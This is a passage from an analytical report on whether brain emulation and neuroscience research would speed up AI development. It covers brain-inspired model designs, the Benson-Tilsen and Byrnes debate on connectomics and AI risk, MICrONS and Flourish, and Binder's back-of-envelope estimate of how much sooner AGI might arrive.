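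Larger models have since far exceeded HRM's scores on ARC-AGI. Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison listed xAI's Grok 4 at 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2, and by late 2026 the best general-purpose models could solve almost all of ARC-AGI-2. Small looped models still perform remarkably well for their size. Shakhvalieva and colleagues' best one has 13.6 million parameters and solves 98% of the hard Sudokus, while a general-purpose model with 27 billion parameters solved none when it had to answer directly. This makes small looped models promising as specialised tools, but no leading laboratory is publicly known to have adopted HRM's two-speed design.

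### A language model with spikes

A biological neuron is silent most of the time and communicates in brief, nearly identical spikes. Engineers imitate this with a unit that accumulates its input and leaks a little at each step:

V ← λV + input.

When V reaches a threshold, the unit sends a spike and resets. If λ is 0.9, the threshold is 1 and the input is 0.4 per step, V goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.08, so the unit sends a spike on the third step. Neuromorphic hardware such as Intel's Loihi 2 chip computes only when a spike arrives.

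In September 2025 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, a pair of language models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. They built the smaller one by converting an existing open model from Alibaba and training it on about 150 billion more tokens. It performed about as well as comparable open models. About 69% of its possible spikes did not occur. With an input of four million tokens, it began its answer over 100 times faster than a standard transformer.

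That speed comes from how SpikingBrain's layers process long text, and the same method would be just as fast without spikes. With an input that long, a standard transformer has to make about eight trillion comparisons between tokens in every layer. SpikingBrain's layers either keep a running summary or look back over a limited stretch of text, so the work grows only in proportion to the length. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released the same month, uses a running summary in three-quarters of its layers, without spikes.

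The spikes offer lower energy use, but the team ran its models on graphics processors, which gain little from silent units, so the energy saving was a forecast about future chips. SpikingBrain draws on a real finding about neurons, but neuroscientists have known it for about a century.

### A memory for surprises

Titans, a design that Ali Behrouz and two colleagues at Google introduced at the start of 2025, addresses the learning gap. They cited the observation that people remember surprising events better than expected ones. Titans has a memory network M whose weights continue to change while the model reads. For each token, the model calculates a key k and a value v, and the memory learns to return v when given k. Its error is

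(M(k) − v)²,

and each update changes M in the direction that reduces this error. Suppose that M simply multiplies the key by a single number, which starts at 0, and that both k and v are 1. With a step size of 0.25, the first update raises the number to 0.5. If the same pair comes up again, the next update raises it only to 0.75, because the pair is now less surprising. Titans also lets old memories fade, and carries some of the surprise over to the tokens that follow.

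The team removed these components one at a time. Each removal made the model worse, and removing the fading of weights hurt it most. The tests show that the components are useful, but not that the brain was needed to find them. The core of the update is the delta rule, which the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960 as a way to train simple adaptive circuits. Letting weights fade and carrying over part of the last update are also standard techniques for training networks.

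This design has come closer to wide use than HRM or spikes have. Qwen3-Next updates its running summary with a closely related method, which other researchers had developed from the delta rule. Outsiders can't tell whether Google's leading models contain such a memory. In November 2025 Behrouz and colleagues followed Titans with Hope, whose memory blocks update at different rates, and compared these rates to brain waves. The same analogy inspired HRM, which used it for solving puzzles rather than storing information.

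The experiments with Titans tested how well it used information from one long sequence, such as a single fact in millions of tokens of text. Titans did not reproduce the way an employee improves over years, which requires selecting what to keep from thousands of separate experiences without losing older skills.

### Why cheaper computation would count as spillover

A chip that performs no new kind of computation can still bring powerful AI sooner if it makes computation cheaper or more energy-efficient. Developers could then train larger models, run more copies, or put capable models into battery-powered robots.

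How much energy-efficient chips would speed up AI depends on what limits developers. If a company can't get more electricity, chips that do the same work with a tenth of the energy would let it run ten times as much computation. If the limit is money and electricity makes up 10% of the company's costs, the same chips would cut its total costs by only 9%, assuming they cost no more to buy.

In practice, the gain from spikes would probably be much smaller than tenfold. If silent units avoid 69% of the arithmetic, but arithmetic uses only a fifth of the energy and moving data uses the rest, total energy use falls by just 14%. To do better, a chip has to keep its memory next to its processors, as the brain does. But Loihi 2 has only about 25 megabytes of memory, so a model with seven billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need nearly 300 chips.

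Software is another obstacle. Today's models multiply large, dense tables of numbers, which suits graphics processors. Zador and colleagues write that brain-like chips will need algorithms designed for spikes from the start. One interim solution is to let each spike carry a number instead of a simple signal. This makes existing models easier to convert, but the spikes less brain-like. Academic groups also lack affordable access to chip factories and to the designs that connect a chip to ordinary memory, while companies have far more reason to improve the processors they already use.

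Emulation research could help neuromorphic computing even if it discovered nothing about the brain. Neuromorphic chips suit large models of spiking neurons, so a well-funded project to emulate a mouse brain would give chip makers a customer and programmers a reason to write the software. AI developers could then use the same chips. The benefit to AI would come from the project's spending, much as the U-Net came from the field's image-processing problems.

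### A three-part test

A borrowed design is a clear case of spillover from brain research if it meets three conditions:

1. It uses a specific finding about the brain, not just a general resemblance.
2. The gain vanishes when researchers remove the borrowed part and keep the data, computation and tuning the same.
3. Developers had no cheaper route to the same gain.

| Design | Specific finding? | Gain vanishes without it? | No cheaper route? |
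|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Partly: areas of the cortex work at different speeds | Mostly no | No: looped networks already existed |
| SpikingBrain | Yes: neurons send sparse spikes | Not the speed; the energy saving awaits suitable chips | No for speed; unknown for energy |
| Titans | Weakly: people remember surprising events | Yes for the update itself | No: the delta rule dates from 1960 |

DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation, which imitates the way synapses protect old memories, comes closer to passing. But a developer who still has the old training data can mix some of it with the new data instead, so the method is most valuable when the old data are no longer available.

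The third condition is the hardest to judge, because an alternative that seems obvious afterwards may not have been obvious at the time. Jolicoeur-Martineau developed TRM by simplifying HRM, and she might not have built it in 2025 if Sapient had not drawn attention to small looped networks. The brain analogy may therefore have led to the idea sooner, even though the final design doesn't need it. It probably saved only a little time, since other groups were already working on looped transformers.

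These designs drew on general facts about the brain that AI developers could have found in a textbook. Like the older history, they are therefore only weak evidence about what the more detailed knowledge from emulation research could do. A learning rule inferred from the brain's wiring and recordings of its activity would meet all three conditions if it let models improve through practice where notes, retraining and existing algorithms had failed.

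## Whether emulation research would reveal the brain's learning algorithm

The biggest worry about spillover from emulation research is that it would uncover the cortex's learning algorithm and AI developers would then use it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Steven Byrnes, who both write about the dangers of advanced AI, debated this in 2026. Both hope that nobody discovers the algorithm soon, but they disagree about whether mapping brains would speed up its discovery.

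### Harm before benefit

Benson-Tilsen thinks a finished emulation of a person would be a great help because the emulated person could make themselves more intelligent and then find a way to protect humanity from AGI. He accepts that one person with so much power would be dangerous, but he expects AGI to wipe out humanity by default, so he considers the risk worth taking.

He objects to what happens on the way to a true emulation, by which he means a program that behaves as a human being would even over long periods. He argues that nobody can build one without first producing partial brain emulations. These need not speak, think or learn. An accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron would count, and so would the tools for making one.

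He expects many partial emulations because some parts of the brain are much harder to study than others. Some regions lie deep, some cell types are rare, and some processes take hours while others take milliseconds. Researchers will therefore master some parts long before others, and AI developers can combine those parts with ordinary machine learning to build more capable systems. He argues that our limited understanding of the brain's algorithms gives some protection for now, and that emulation research would erode it.

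On this view, solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems does harm, and only solving nearly all of them does good. A simple formula shows what the argument depends on. Let p be the chance that a project finishes a true emulation, and B the benefit if it does. Let q be the chance that it produces partial emulations AI developers can use, and H the harm from bringing AGI sooner. The project's expected value is

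pB − qH.

If usable partial emulations always come first, q is at least as large as p. With invented figures of 2% for p and 40% for q, the project is worth doing only if B is more than 20 times H. Benson-Tilsen expects a wide gap between p and q because it is much easier to get some of a brain's abilities into a computer than all of them.

One critic replied that a sensible project would start with flies and mice, whose emulations could not threaten anyone. Benson-Tilsen answered that somebody else could copy the mouse emulation, enlarge its cortex many times over and train the result, then try a monkey or a chimpanzee if that failed. This is a serious danger only if the emulation includes whatever lets the animal learn. A program that reproduced a mouse's brain activity with fixed synapses would not learn, so enlarging it would be of little use.

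He also draws a parallel with AI alignment, the attempt to give AI systems goals that people would endorse. In his account, alignment researchers who worked publicly on the foundations of powerful AI sped up its development without learning how to make it safe. The parallel is imperfect because alignment researchers study the same kind of system that AI developers build, so developers can use their results directly. A finding about neurons has to be translated into an AI design first, and designs borrowed from neuroscience have often owed little of their performance to the brain.

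### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Emulation researchers cannot measure everything in a human brain, so they will have to infer much of it. In a 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues suggest starting with complete emulations of small animals. Researchers would use these to train models that predict how a neuron or synapse behaves from its structure, then apply the models to larger brains. In the mouse cortex, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength, which supports this plan.

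Benson-Tilsen argues that every gap in an emulation that researchers fill by training weakens the case that the emulation is safe. An emulation is supposed to have human motives because researchers copied it from a human. If they train the missing parts until the whole performs well, those parts may work differently from the ones people have. Usefulness is also easier to measure than human likeness in the ways that matter, so capability should improve faster. He imagines an emulation that matches someone for about 30 seconds, then gradually becomes more alien because its learning rules only do a similar job to the human ones. AI developers could use the same method without caring whether the result resembles a person.

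A fly model from 2024 provides some evidence on this. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network using the wiring of part of the fruit fly's visual system, taken from a connectome, and trained the unknown properties of its neurons and synapses to detect motion. The trained network predicted many responses that other researchers had measured in real fly neurons. Training on a useful task made the model more like a fly, probably because the known wiring left few ways to do the task. The model was not a breakthrough for AI, since engineers already had good motion detectors.

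Benson-Tilsen's concern is more plausible for learning. A wiring map limits how signals can travel through a circuit within a second, but it puts much weaker limits on how the circuit's synapses should change over a week. Researchers also have far fewer measurements of slow changes to check a trained model against.

### Attempts to avoid partial emulations

An emulation project could reproduce only the fast electrical activity of neurons and leave out learning. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would avoid the most dangerous discovery, but thinks it would also remove most of the benefit. Such an emulation might be accurate for a minute, but it could not form lasting memories or new concepts, and he guesses that it would be about as useful as a modern language model. This option also limits his argument because, as he notes, the 2025 report's minimum standard for an emulation does not seem to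 require any model of how synapses change. Researchers could meet that standard in several species without discovering how the cortex learns.

Another proposal is to copy a brain without understanding it, by scanning every relevant detail and running the result. Benson-Tilsen considers this coherent in theory but hopeless in practice, because researchers would need shortcuts, test models and partial datasets. Anyone able to copy a whole cortex could have copied a piece of it earlier. Byrnes rejects the proposal because it would need too much computation. For example, he says the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time if it had to simulate every transistor.

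Secrecy might keep the partial results from spreading, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that a project this large could keep its methods secret for the many years it would need. Staff would leave, and rivals would benefit just from learning that something was possible.

He allows for exceptions. Partial emulations may be harder for AI developers to use than he thinks, or an emulation without learning might be both easy to build and useful. If another group had already found the brain's algorithms but had not yet turned them into powerful AI, an emulation project would reveal little new and might be worth a race. He also doesn't object to most neuroscience, which he thinks is fairly unlikely to produce partial emulations soon, and he leans slightly toward thinking that brain mapping on its own does more good than harm. He says he is not a neuroscientist and formed most of these opinions recently.

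### Byrnes's two kinds of brain circuit

Byrnes (2023) had made the case for brain mapping three years earlier in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* ("x-risk" means existential risk). He divides the brain by function. In his account, the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) run large learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem, at the base of the brain, form what he calls the Steering Subsystem. It contains, among other things, the innate drives that make pain bad, and food good when one is hungry, as well as the social drives to which he traces friendship and morality.

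In temporal-difference learning terms, the learning areas learn V, the value of each situation, and the Steering Subsystem supplies much of r, the reward. AI developers mostly want better ways to learn V, but Byrnes wants to know how a brain calculates r, because people who build an AI that learns like a brain will have to choose its rewards.

| | Learning areas, especially the cortex | Steering Subsystem |
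|---|---|---|
| Structure | Similar circuits repeated over a large area | A few thousand distinct groups of neurons |
| What a wiring map mainly adds | A record of what one animal has learned | The circuits behind innate drives |
| Likely use in AI | More capable learning | Better choice of rewards |

Byrnes thinks the order of discovery matters a great deal. If researchers work out the cortex before the drives, developers could build powerful AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone. Working out the drives first would at least give developers a working example to study. Byrnes complains that nearly all the neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the learning areas.

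Mapping could help correct this imbalance. He estimates that specialist laboratories carefully characterise about ten groups of Steering Subsystem neurons a year. If there are 3,000 groups, the work will take 300 years at that rate. A wiring map could show which groups connect to the circuits of interest, so that laboratories could study those first, though it would not replace the studies themselves.

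Marblestone and Payne make a similar case to policymakers in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. Training a language model on people's ratings shapes its outward behaviour but may leave its internal drives unclear. Marblestone and Payne argue that the brain's reward circuits could suggest better designs, and that maps of small pieces of cortex are not enough because they omit the deep structures involved in reward, self-control and social behaviour. Byrnes has said he played some part in creating the essay, so it is not an independent endorsement of his view.

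The safety benefit is also speculative. Byrnes stresses that nobody could find the circuits for compassion on a brain map without a theory of what to look for. Benson-Tilsen is more pessimistic, and thinks research that avoids the question of how intelligence works will probably fail to explain what values are, or what happens to them when a mind changes itself. Byrnes replies that this standard is too high. He argues that people entrust the world to each new generation without being able to predict its decisions, and that a sufficiently good disposition might be enough for an AI too.

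### What a wiring map reveals about learning

Byrnes compares the connectome of a cortex to the weights of a trained network. Someone with every weight of a language model would have much of what the model had learned, but only indirect evidence of the procedure that trained it. Similarly, a connectome shows a brain at death, after years of learning.

He adds that researchers hardly need whole brains to study the cortex. If its circuits repeat, a small sample should contain most of what matters. Neuroscientists have studied small samples for decades. They have published thousands of studies of recurring circuits and have atlases of the genes active in each type of cell in the mouse cortex. Byrnes considers it very unlikely that a whole-brain map would reveal anything about a patch of cortex that some small laboratory had not already measured. Benson-Tilsen is less sure, because the human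 cortex may differ from a mouse's in ways that would give developers new ideas.

Snapshots do hold some clues about learning. In 2022 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues searched an early MICrONS map for neurons that had formed two synapses on the same partner. Two such synapses have shared much of their history of activity. They tended to be either both large or both small, as one would expect if the activity of the two cells helps set the size of their synapses. Many learning rules would produce this pattern, so the finding narrows the possibilities without identifying the rule. The map covered only a tiny piece of cortex, which supports Byrnes's point that whole brains add little here.

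A study of the elephantnose fish is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's position. A team led by Columbia University mapped part of the fish's hindbrain that learns to predict its sensory input. According to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, the researchers combined the connectome with other information to produce the most complete mechanistic model of learning in any vertebrate brain so far. The circuit resembles the cerebellum, which Byrnes lists as a learning area. But the connectome was not enough on its own. A small, specialised circuit is also much easier to model than the cortex, and the study has not given AI developers a new method.

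Byrnes's argument therefore works fairly well for wiring maps of the cortex, from which he expects only slight help with the learning algorithm. It is less reassuring about the rest of emulation research. To build an emulation that learns, researchers would have to record neural activity and track synapses while an animal acquired a skill, then build models that changed in the same way. Success would give them a working version of the learning algorithm, or something close to it.

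Byrnes thinks that to understand a brain area, researchers need measurements, an idea of what the area is for, an algorithm that could plausibly do that job, and many hours to fit these together. If measurements of the cortex are already plentiful, researchers probably lack theory, as Gershman also argues, and AI research may supply it. Emulation research would then be less to blame for the discovery of the brain's learning algorithm, but that discovery would be more likely.

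### What counts as a dangerous discovery

Byrnes narrows the danger further by separating what a brain knows from how it works out something new. He thinks language models are very good at applying existing knowledge, so copying the knowledge in a cortex would give developers little. A low-fidelity emulation would worry him only if it could work out things nobody had worked out before.

That boundary is less clear now that AI systems have proved famous mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. The cortex's method is no longer the only way to produce original results. The clearest remaining difference is continual learning. A rule that let a model keep improving with practice, efficiently and reliably, would be valuable even to developers whose systems already outperform people at mathematics.

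### Where the two sides agree

Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes agree that a project that set out to create true human emulations and got close would produce dangerous capabilities before it finished. Byrnes said so explicitly in 2026, and his earlier essay reached a similar conclusion. He argued that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it would also understand it well enough to build brain-like AGI, and that someone would probably do that first. They also agree that a connectome alone is not an emulation.

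Byrnes does think emulation could nearly keep pace with brain-like AGI if researchers had already stored a complete human connectome when someone worked out the brain's algorithms, because they could start building an emulation at once. With good secrecy and some luck, the world might even have emulations for a few years before brain-like AGI. In 2023 he thought it "not crazy" to hope for a human connectome in the 2030s. A software engineer at a Princeton connectomics laboratory replied that even a mouse connectome within about a decade would be somewhat optimistic. By 2026 Byrnes was describing a basic human connectome as a goal for about 2040, 2050 or later.

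Even with a stored connectome, emulation might lag far behind AI. An emulation needs information that the connectome leaves out, perhaps including memories held in gene activity. AI developers could use artificial parts in place of whatever they did not understand, while an emulation project would have to find the biological ones.

The two still disagree about whether to fund brain mapping by itself. Byrnes would accept a small chance of speeding up AGI in exchange for a good chance of learning something important about alignment. Benson-Tilsen distrusts such trade-offs because he thinks earlier ones turned out badly and funders could not tell in advance which would. Byrnes agrees about much of the history but says people still have to judge each proposal on its merits. He points out that research on rewards is unusual because developers can build AGI without it and mostly ignore it, so it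 may not happen in time unless someone deliberately pursues it.

### MICrONS as a test

One large programme, Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), set out to improve AI by mapping the cortex. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started it in the mid-2010s with a reported budget of about $100 million. The agency wanted to reverse-engineer the brain's computations and use them in machine learning. In 1979 Francis Crick, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA, had given the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons as an example of something scientists could not sensibly ask for. The Allen Institute's *Attempting the impossible* describes how his essay inspired some of the people who later attempted it.

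The programme was a great success as neuroscience. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* describes the results the consortium published in ten papers in April 2025. The map covers 200,000 cells and 523 million connections in the visual cortex of one mouse. Before removing the tissue, researchers recorded the activity of 76,000 cells while the mouse watched video clips.

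John Ngai, who directs the initiative, writes that the answer to whether AI can improve by learning how the brain learns is now closer to "yes", but his evidence does not support that claim. He lists discoveries about the mouse, such as wiring patterns specific to certain cell types and how some cells slow down a circuit. On AI, he writes only that the work "will likely" inform future models, and he names no method that developers have adopted. His agency also helped pay for the research.

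Several MICrONS researchers took part in the 2019 experiment that used recordings of neural activity in mice to make an image network more robust to noise. The experiment did not use data on the brain's wiring, and it did not identify a learning rule.

Patel, the programme participant who concluded that costly experiments had done little for AI, explains that AI engineers adjust a network's design, loss function, learning algorithm and training data, and rarely need a biological experiment to do so. He recalls "jaw-dropping claims" in grant proposals that promised advances in AI. He also quotes Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit more computation have repeatedly beaten systems that build in human ideas about thinking.

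Sutton's bitter lesson is a good reason to doubt the value of copying particular brain structures, but less of a reason to dismiss the cortex's learning algorithm, because Sutton names learning as one of the general methods that benefit from more computation. If the cortex has a better learning algorithm, the lesson suggests that developers would gain a great deal from it.

MICrONS was also a poor test of whether anyone can find that algorithm. The mouse watched videos and did not have to learn a new task. Researchers mapped the wiring only once, after the mouse died, and only in one cubic millimetre of its brain. Patel gave his verdict before the main papers appeared, so he could not consider later work on the data. He does not rule out later successes.

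Benson-Tilsen explains the lack of benefits so far by saying that neuroscience is hard and has not come very far, so AI developers have had little to take. This would be true whether the field was about to deliver a great deal or never would, so the lack of past benefits doesn't show whether future research will help AI. His main claim is about what a project would release if it came close to a human emulation. MICrONS came nowhere near that, so its record is better evidence about ordinary brain mapping, which Patel and Byrnes both expect to be of little help to AI.

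A follow-up programme at the US National Institutes of Health, BRAIN CONNECTS, aims to map an entire mouse brain, about 500 times the volume of the MICrONS sample. If Byrnes is right, most of what researchers learn from it will be about the deep regions that MICrONS left out.

### Who is looking for the algorithm

Some of the people behind MICrONS are still pursuing its original purpose at Flourish, an American start-up. The company has raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Bezos, the founder of Amazon, provided about a fifth of the money. Other backers include Alphabet's investment arm GV, Lux Capital and the healthcare investor Catalio.

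Jacob Vogelstein, who conceived and led MICrONS, later co-founded Catalio, which helped to found Flourish. In a citybiz article reprinted in Simplify's *Flourish AI*, another Catalio co-founder says the idea for Flourish came from MICrONS, and Vogelstein says the company "is looking for the algorithms underlying intelligence". His brother Joshua, a professor at Johns Hopkins, also co-founded Flourish and, according to Catalio, the Open Connectome Project, which shares brain-mapping data.

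Flourish says it wants to make AI that learns continuously and uses far less energy. One of its leaders, the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon, wants an artificial brain that runs on 50 watts or less, compared with about 20 for a human brain. The company plans to set up its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes to study cortical columns, small vertical groups of neurons that may be repeating units of the cortex. SiliconANGLE reports that Flourish expects a breakthrough within five years and plans to offer a continuously learning model on consumer devices before then.

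The investment shows that a well-funded AI developer would want any finding about how the cortex learns, but it is not evidence that such a finding is near. The citybiz article, drawing on a report in WIRED, says that Reardon and his co-founder Rob Williams do not really know how to build a system that matches the brain. Flourish could also meet its energy target through better chips and software without discovering how the cortex learns.

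Other groups have similar aims. Benson-Tilsen says Astera Neuro has a plan and funding comparable to Flourish's. The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, starts from published neuroscience, so it does not depend on anyone mapping a whole brain. With support from the Gates Foundation, it builds open-source software based on Hawkins's theory that each cortical column learns its own models of objects and that columns combine their guesses in a kind of vote.

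Some supporters of emulation would welcome the spillover too. In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, Koene (2024) considers a scenario in which companies spend between $100 billion and $1 trillion on a computing cluster and still do not reach AGI. Further progress might then depend on new algorithms, possibly from the human brain, so he recommends emulation research as a hedge. He wants researchers to use detailed scans of particular brains to find out how different brain regions work together. AI progress has not stalled in the way he describes, but his proposal supports Benson-Tilsen's suspicion that an emulation project could readily become a source of ideas for AI.

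None of these efforts is strictly a spillover, because their purpose is to improve AI. They matter to the objection because they change what an emulation project could add. While Flourish and its rivals are still searching for the brain's learning algorithm, new recordings and models of learning from emulation researchers could give them the information they are missing. If Flourish or a rival finds the algorithm first, emulation research will have much less left to reveal.

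## How much emulation research could speed up AI

If emulation research reveals something about how the cortex learns, the harm depends on how much sooner powerful AI arrives as a result. Few people have tried to estimate this. In 2026, Damon Binder estimated that a $100 million project would bring powerful AI forward by less than a day.

Binder studies existential risks for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, according to AI Frontiers' page *Damon Binder*. He posted the estimate under the user name djbinder, whose profile describes the same career. He says the ideas are his own but that Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the calculation. The inputs are rough guesses, but the method is simple enough to check and rerun with other guesses.

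### The calculation

Suppose that AI developers will reach AGI in T years, and that a share f of their progress comes from neuroscience. Neuroscience then contributes fT years' worth of progress. If the world spends N dollars a year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, it spends NT dollars over the whole period, and a project that costs C dollars adds a fraction C/(NT) to that. If the contribution grows in proportion to the money, the project brings AGI forward by

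fT × C/(NT) = f × C/N.

The length of the wait, T, cancels out. A longer wait gives neuroscience more progress to contribute to, but it also makes the project a smaller share of the neuroscience done in that time.

Binder's central guess for f is 3%. He estimates that the world spends $1–2 billion a year on the fields most relevant to AI, such as computational neuroscience and connectomics, so $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending. The result is

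0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 years,

or about 0.8 days. His low guesses of 1% and 5% give 0.2 days, and his high guesses of 10% and 10% give about four days.

Binder's table labels these results as days "per year of AI timeline", which would mean that the project saves eight days if AGI is ten years away. This contradicts his derivation, in which the saving doesn't depend on how far away AGI is. C/N is dollars divided by dollars per year, which gives years, so 0.8 days is the total saving. The label would be correct for a project that spent $100 million every year until AGI arrived.

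### Where the 3% comes from

Binder's main evidence is a list of 20 major deep learning innovations, sorted by the strength of their connection to neuroscience. The connection is "strong" if neuroscience was a direct cause and "weak" if engineers would plausibly have had the idea anyway.

| Influence | Number | Innovations |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | The neural network itself; convolutional networks |
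| Weak | 5 | Temporal-difference learning, experience replay, attention and two others |
| None | 13 | Backpropagation, dropout, the transformer, image generation by diffusion, training on people's ratings and eight others |

Binder does not explain how he turned the list into percentages. If a strong influence counts as one and a weak influence as a half, neuroscience scores 4.5 out of 20, or 23%, close to the 20% he gives as a generous figure for the whole history. Of the 13 innovations since 2011, two had a weak influence and the rest had none, which gives 8% by the same rule, compared with Binder's 5%. He considers the contribution over the past five years negligible.

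Binder's other evidence is how AI companies spend their money. He puts global spending on AI research and development at $100–200 billion a year and spending on relevant neuroscience at $2–4 billion, or about 2% as much. If neuroscience contributed far more to AI than its share of the money, companies could gain by moving tens of billions into it, but they haven't. He settles on an average of 3%, although he thinks the most likely value is zero.

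AI companies might spend little on neuroscience even if it were valuable to them, because neuroscientists usually publish their findings and a company can wait and use them for free. Low spending is therefore weaker evidence against the value of neuroscience than it looks. Flourish's $500 million shows that some investors see an opportunity here, but it is less than 1% of what the industry spends on AI research in a year.

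Binder also uses several figures for neuroscience spending. He uses $2–4 billion in the comparison with industry and $1–2 billion in the calculation. Elsewhere he quotes a total of only $0.5 billion from the 2025 report on brain emulation. If f stays at 3%, spending of $3 billion a year would lower the saving to 0.4 days, and $0.5 billion would raise it to about two days.

If the spending argument were the only evidence, the uncertain figure would not matter at all. Let A be yearly spending on AI research, and suppose that neuroscience contributes exactly in proportion to its budget, so f = N/A. The saving is then

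(N/A) × (C/N) = C/A,

which for $100 million and $150 billion comes to about six hours. That is the answer if a dollar of brain research does as much for AI as a dollar of AI research. Binder's central estimate implies that it does about three times as much, so he has not stacked the calculation against neuroscience.

### A breakthrough and a bigger budget

An average based on many small contributions might miss a rare large one. Binder therefore considers a scenario in which deep learning eventually stalls and the missing idea is easiest to find in the brain. He gives this a 20% chance per decade and assumes the discovery would bring AGI forward by five years. The expected gain is 0.2 × 5 = 1 year per decade, which makes f 10%. He thinks this estimate is generous. With it, a $100 million project would save 2.6 days.

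An actual emulation would cost much more than $100 million. Schons has guessed that the first convincing emulation of a mouse will cost about $1 billion, and the first of a human tens of billions, though he says that either figure could be ten times too low. The same formula gives these savings:

| Size of project | If f is 3% | If f is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.8 days | 2.6 days |
| $1 billion | 8 days | 26 days |
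| $10 billion | 2.5 months | 8 months |

For the largest project the formula slightly overstates the effect of a possible breakthrough, because researchers can make the discovery only once. If the project spent its $10 billion evenly over a decade, it would raise spending on relevant neuroscience by 70%. If every dollar has the same chance of leading to the discovery, the chance of a breakthrough in that decade rises from 20% to

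1 − 0.8^1.7 ≈ 32%,

and the expected saving is about seven months.

That average is a poor description of what would happen, because the project would make no difference to when AGI arrives in about eight cases out of nine and would bring it five years sooner in the other. A funder who worries about catastrophe should care mostly about the case where AGI comes sooner.

### Whether past shares predict future ones

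Several of Binder's classifications are open to dispute. Hassabis and colleagues credit neuroscience with dropout, experience replay and temporal-difference learning, and Zador and colleagues add the transformer's attention mechanism. If all four count as strong influences, the share for the whole history rises from 23% to 35%, and a $100 million project would save nine days. Gershman's histories suggest a share near zero. The estimated time saved can therefore vary more than tenfold depending on how the history is interpreted, but a project of this size would be unimportant across that range.

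A more serious problem is that the list counts every innovation equally. The neural network is one entry out of 20, but most of the others are improvements to neural networks.

The sample of 13 major innovations is also small. Even if one in five such innovations owed a lot to neuroscience, a run of 13 with no strong influence would happen by chance about 5% of the time (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055). The record since 2011 makes it unlikely that neuroscience is a leading source of AI methods, but it is too small to distinguish well between a share of 2% and one of 10%.

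Neuroscientists now have much more data, and more theories from AI to test on it, which suggests that brain research will contribute a larger share of AI advances than it has in the past. But AI developers also have far more ways to find methods without studying the brain, which would tend to reduce that share.

### Whether progress follows the money

The formula assumes that twice the money buys twice the spillover, but the returns on brain research depend on reaching certain thresholds. Imaging one mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, so $100 million would not pay for even the imaging. But a funder rarely knows in advance where such a threshold lies, and a project too small to reach it alone may still take the whole field past it. Proportional returns can therefore be a fair average even when the actual returns are uneven.

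*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial brain emulations cause most of the damage. If that is right, the first few hundred million dollars might do almost nothing for AI, while later money might speed it up a great deal. Nobody has yet come close to emulating a human brain, so historical averages don't cover that later spending. They would therefore underestimate how much a project that was serious about finishing would speed up AI.

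A sudden increase in funding could also buy less progress per dollar than average. Binder reports that fewer than 500 people in the world work specifically on brain emulation, and thinks their yearly funding is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars. A $100 million project would equal several years of that funding. It would have to train new people or hire them from neighbouring fields, where some of them would have done useful work anyway.

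### Whether emulation research is typical neuroscience

Binder treats a dollar spent on emulation as equal to a dollar spent on the average project in his chosen fields. A more flexible version of the formula includes a relevance factor, m:

saving = m × f × C/N.

If money spent on emulation research is ten times as useful to AI developers as money spent on ordinary neuroscience, m is 10 and a $100 million project saves eight days. If it is a tenth as useful, the project saves about two hours.

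The right value of m depends on what the project spends money on. Microscopes, tissue preparation and proofreading probably have a low m, since even a complete wiring map of the cortex would give only indirect evidence of how it learns. Models of fast electrical activity that leave out learning, which Binder says make up most existing work on emulation, probably have a low m too.

Research on how neurons change would have a much higher m. In each experiment, a laboratory would grow a neuron of a known type in a dish, stimulate it, wait for a set time, preserve it and measure the molecules inside. Binder estimates that at $30–100 a measurement, plus equipment, a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. A million might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own simple rules, but researchers might need a hundred million or more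 if the rules depend heavily on context. Binder writes that nobody has tried to learn the full set of rules for even one type of neuron.

The same $100 million could therefore pay for part of a scan or for a first attempt at measuring how neurons learn, and the formula gives 0.8 days either way. People who raise the spillover objection fear something much closer to the second project. That project would still not reveal the cortex's learning algorithm, because a neuron in a dish does not receive the natural activity of a brain, and a rule for how one cell changes does not explain how billions of cells change in a way that improves the whole. But AI developers could test a candidate rule in a large simulated network, which would cost less than the measurements.

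The most important input is probably m, and there is no historical record to estimate it from. The formula also stops making sense for a large project aimed at learning, with an m of 10. With $10 billion and an f of 3%, it gives a saving of two years, but no project can save more time than remains.

### Better algorithms from elsewhere

Algorithms matter a great deal to AI progress, so a new learning algorithm could be valuable. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. He has seen the unpublished figures. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish made the same point in remarks reported by IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*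 (2026), and added that progress may speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

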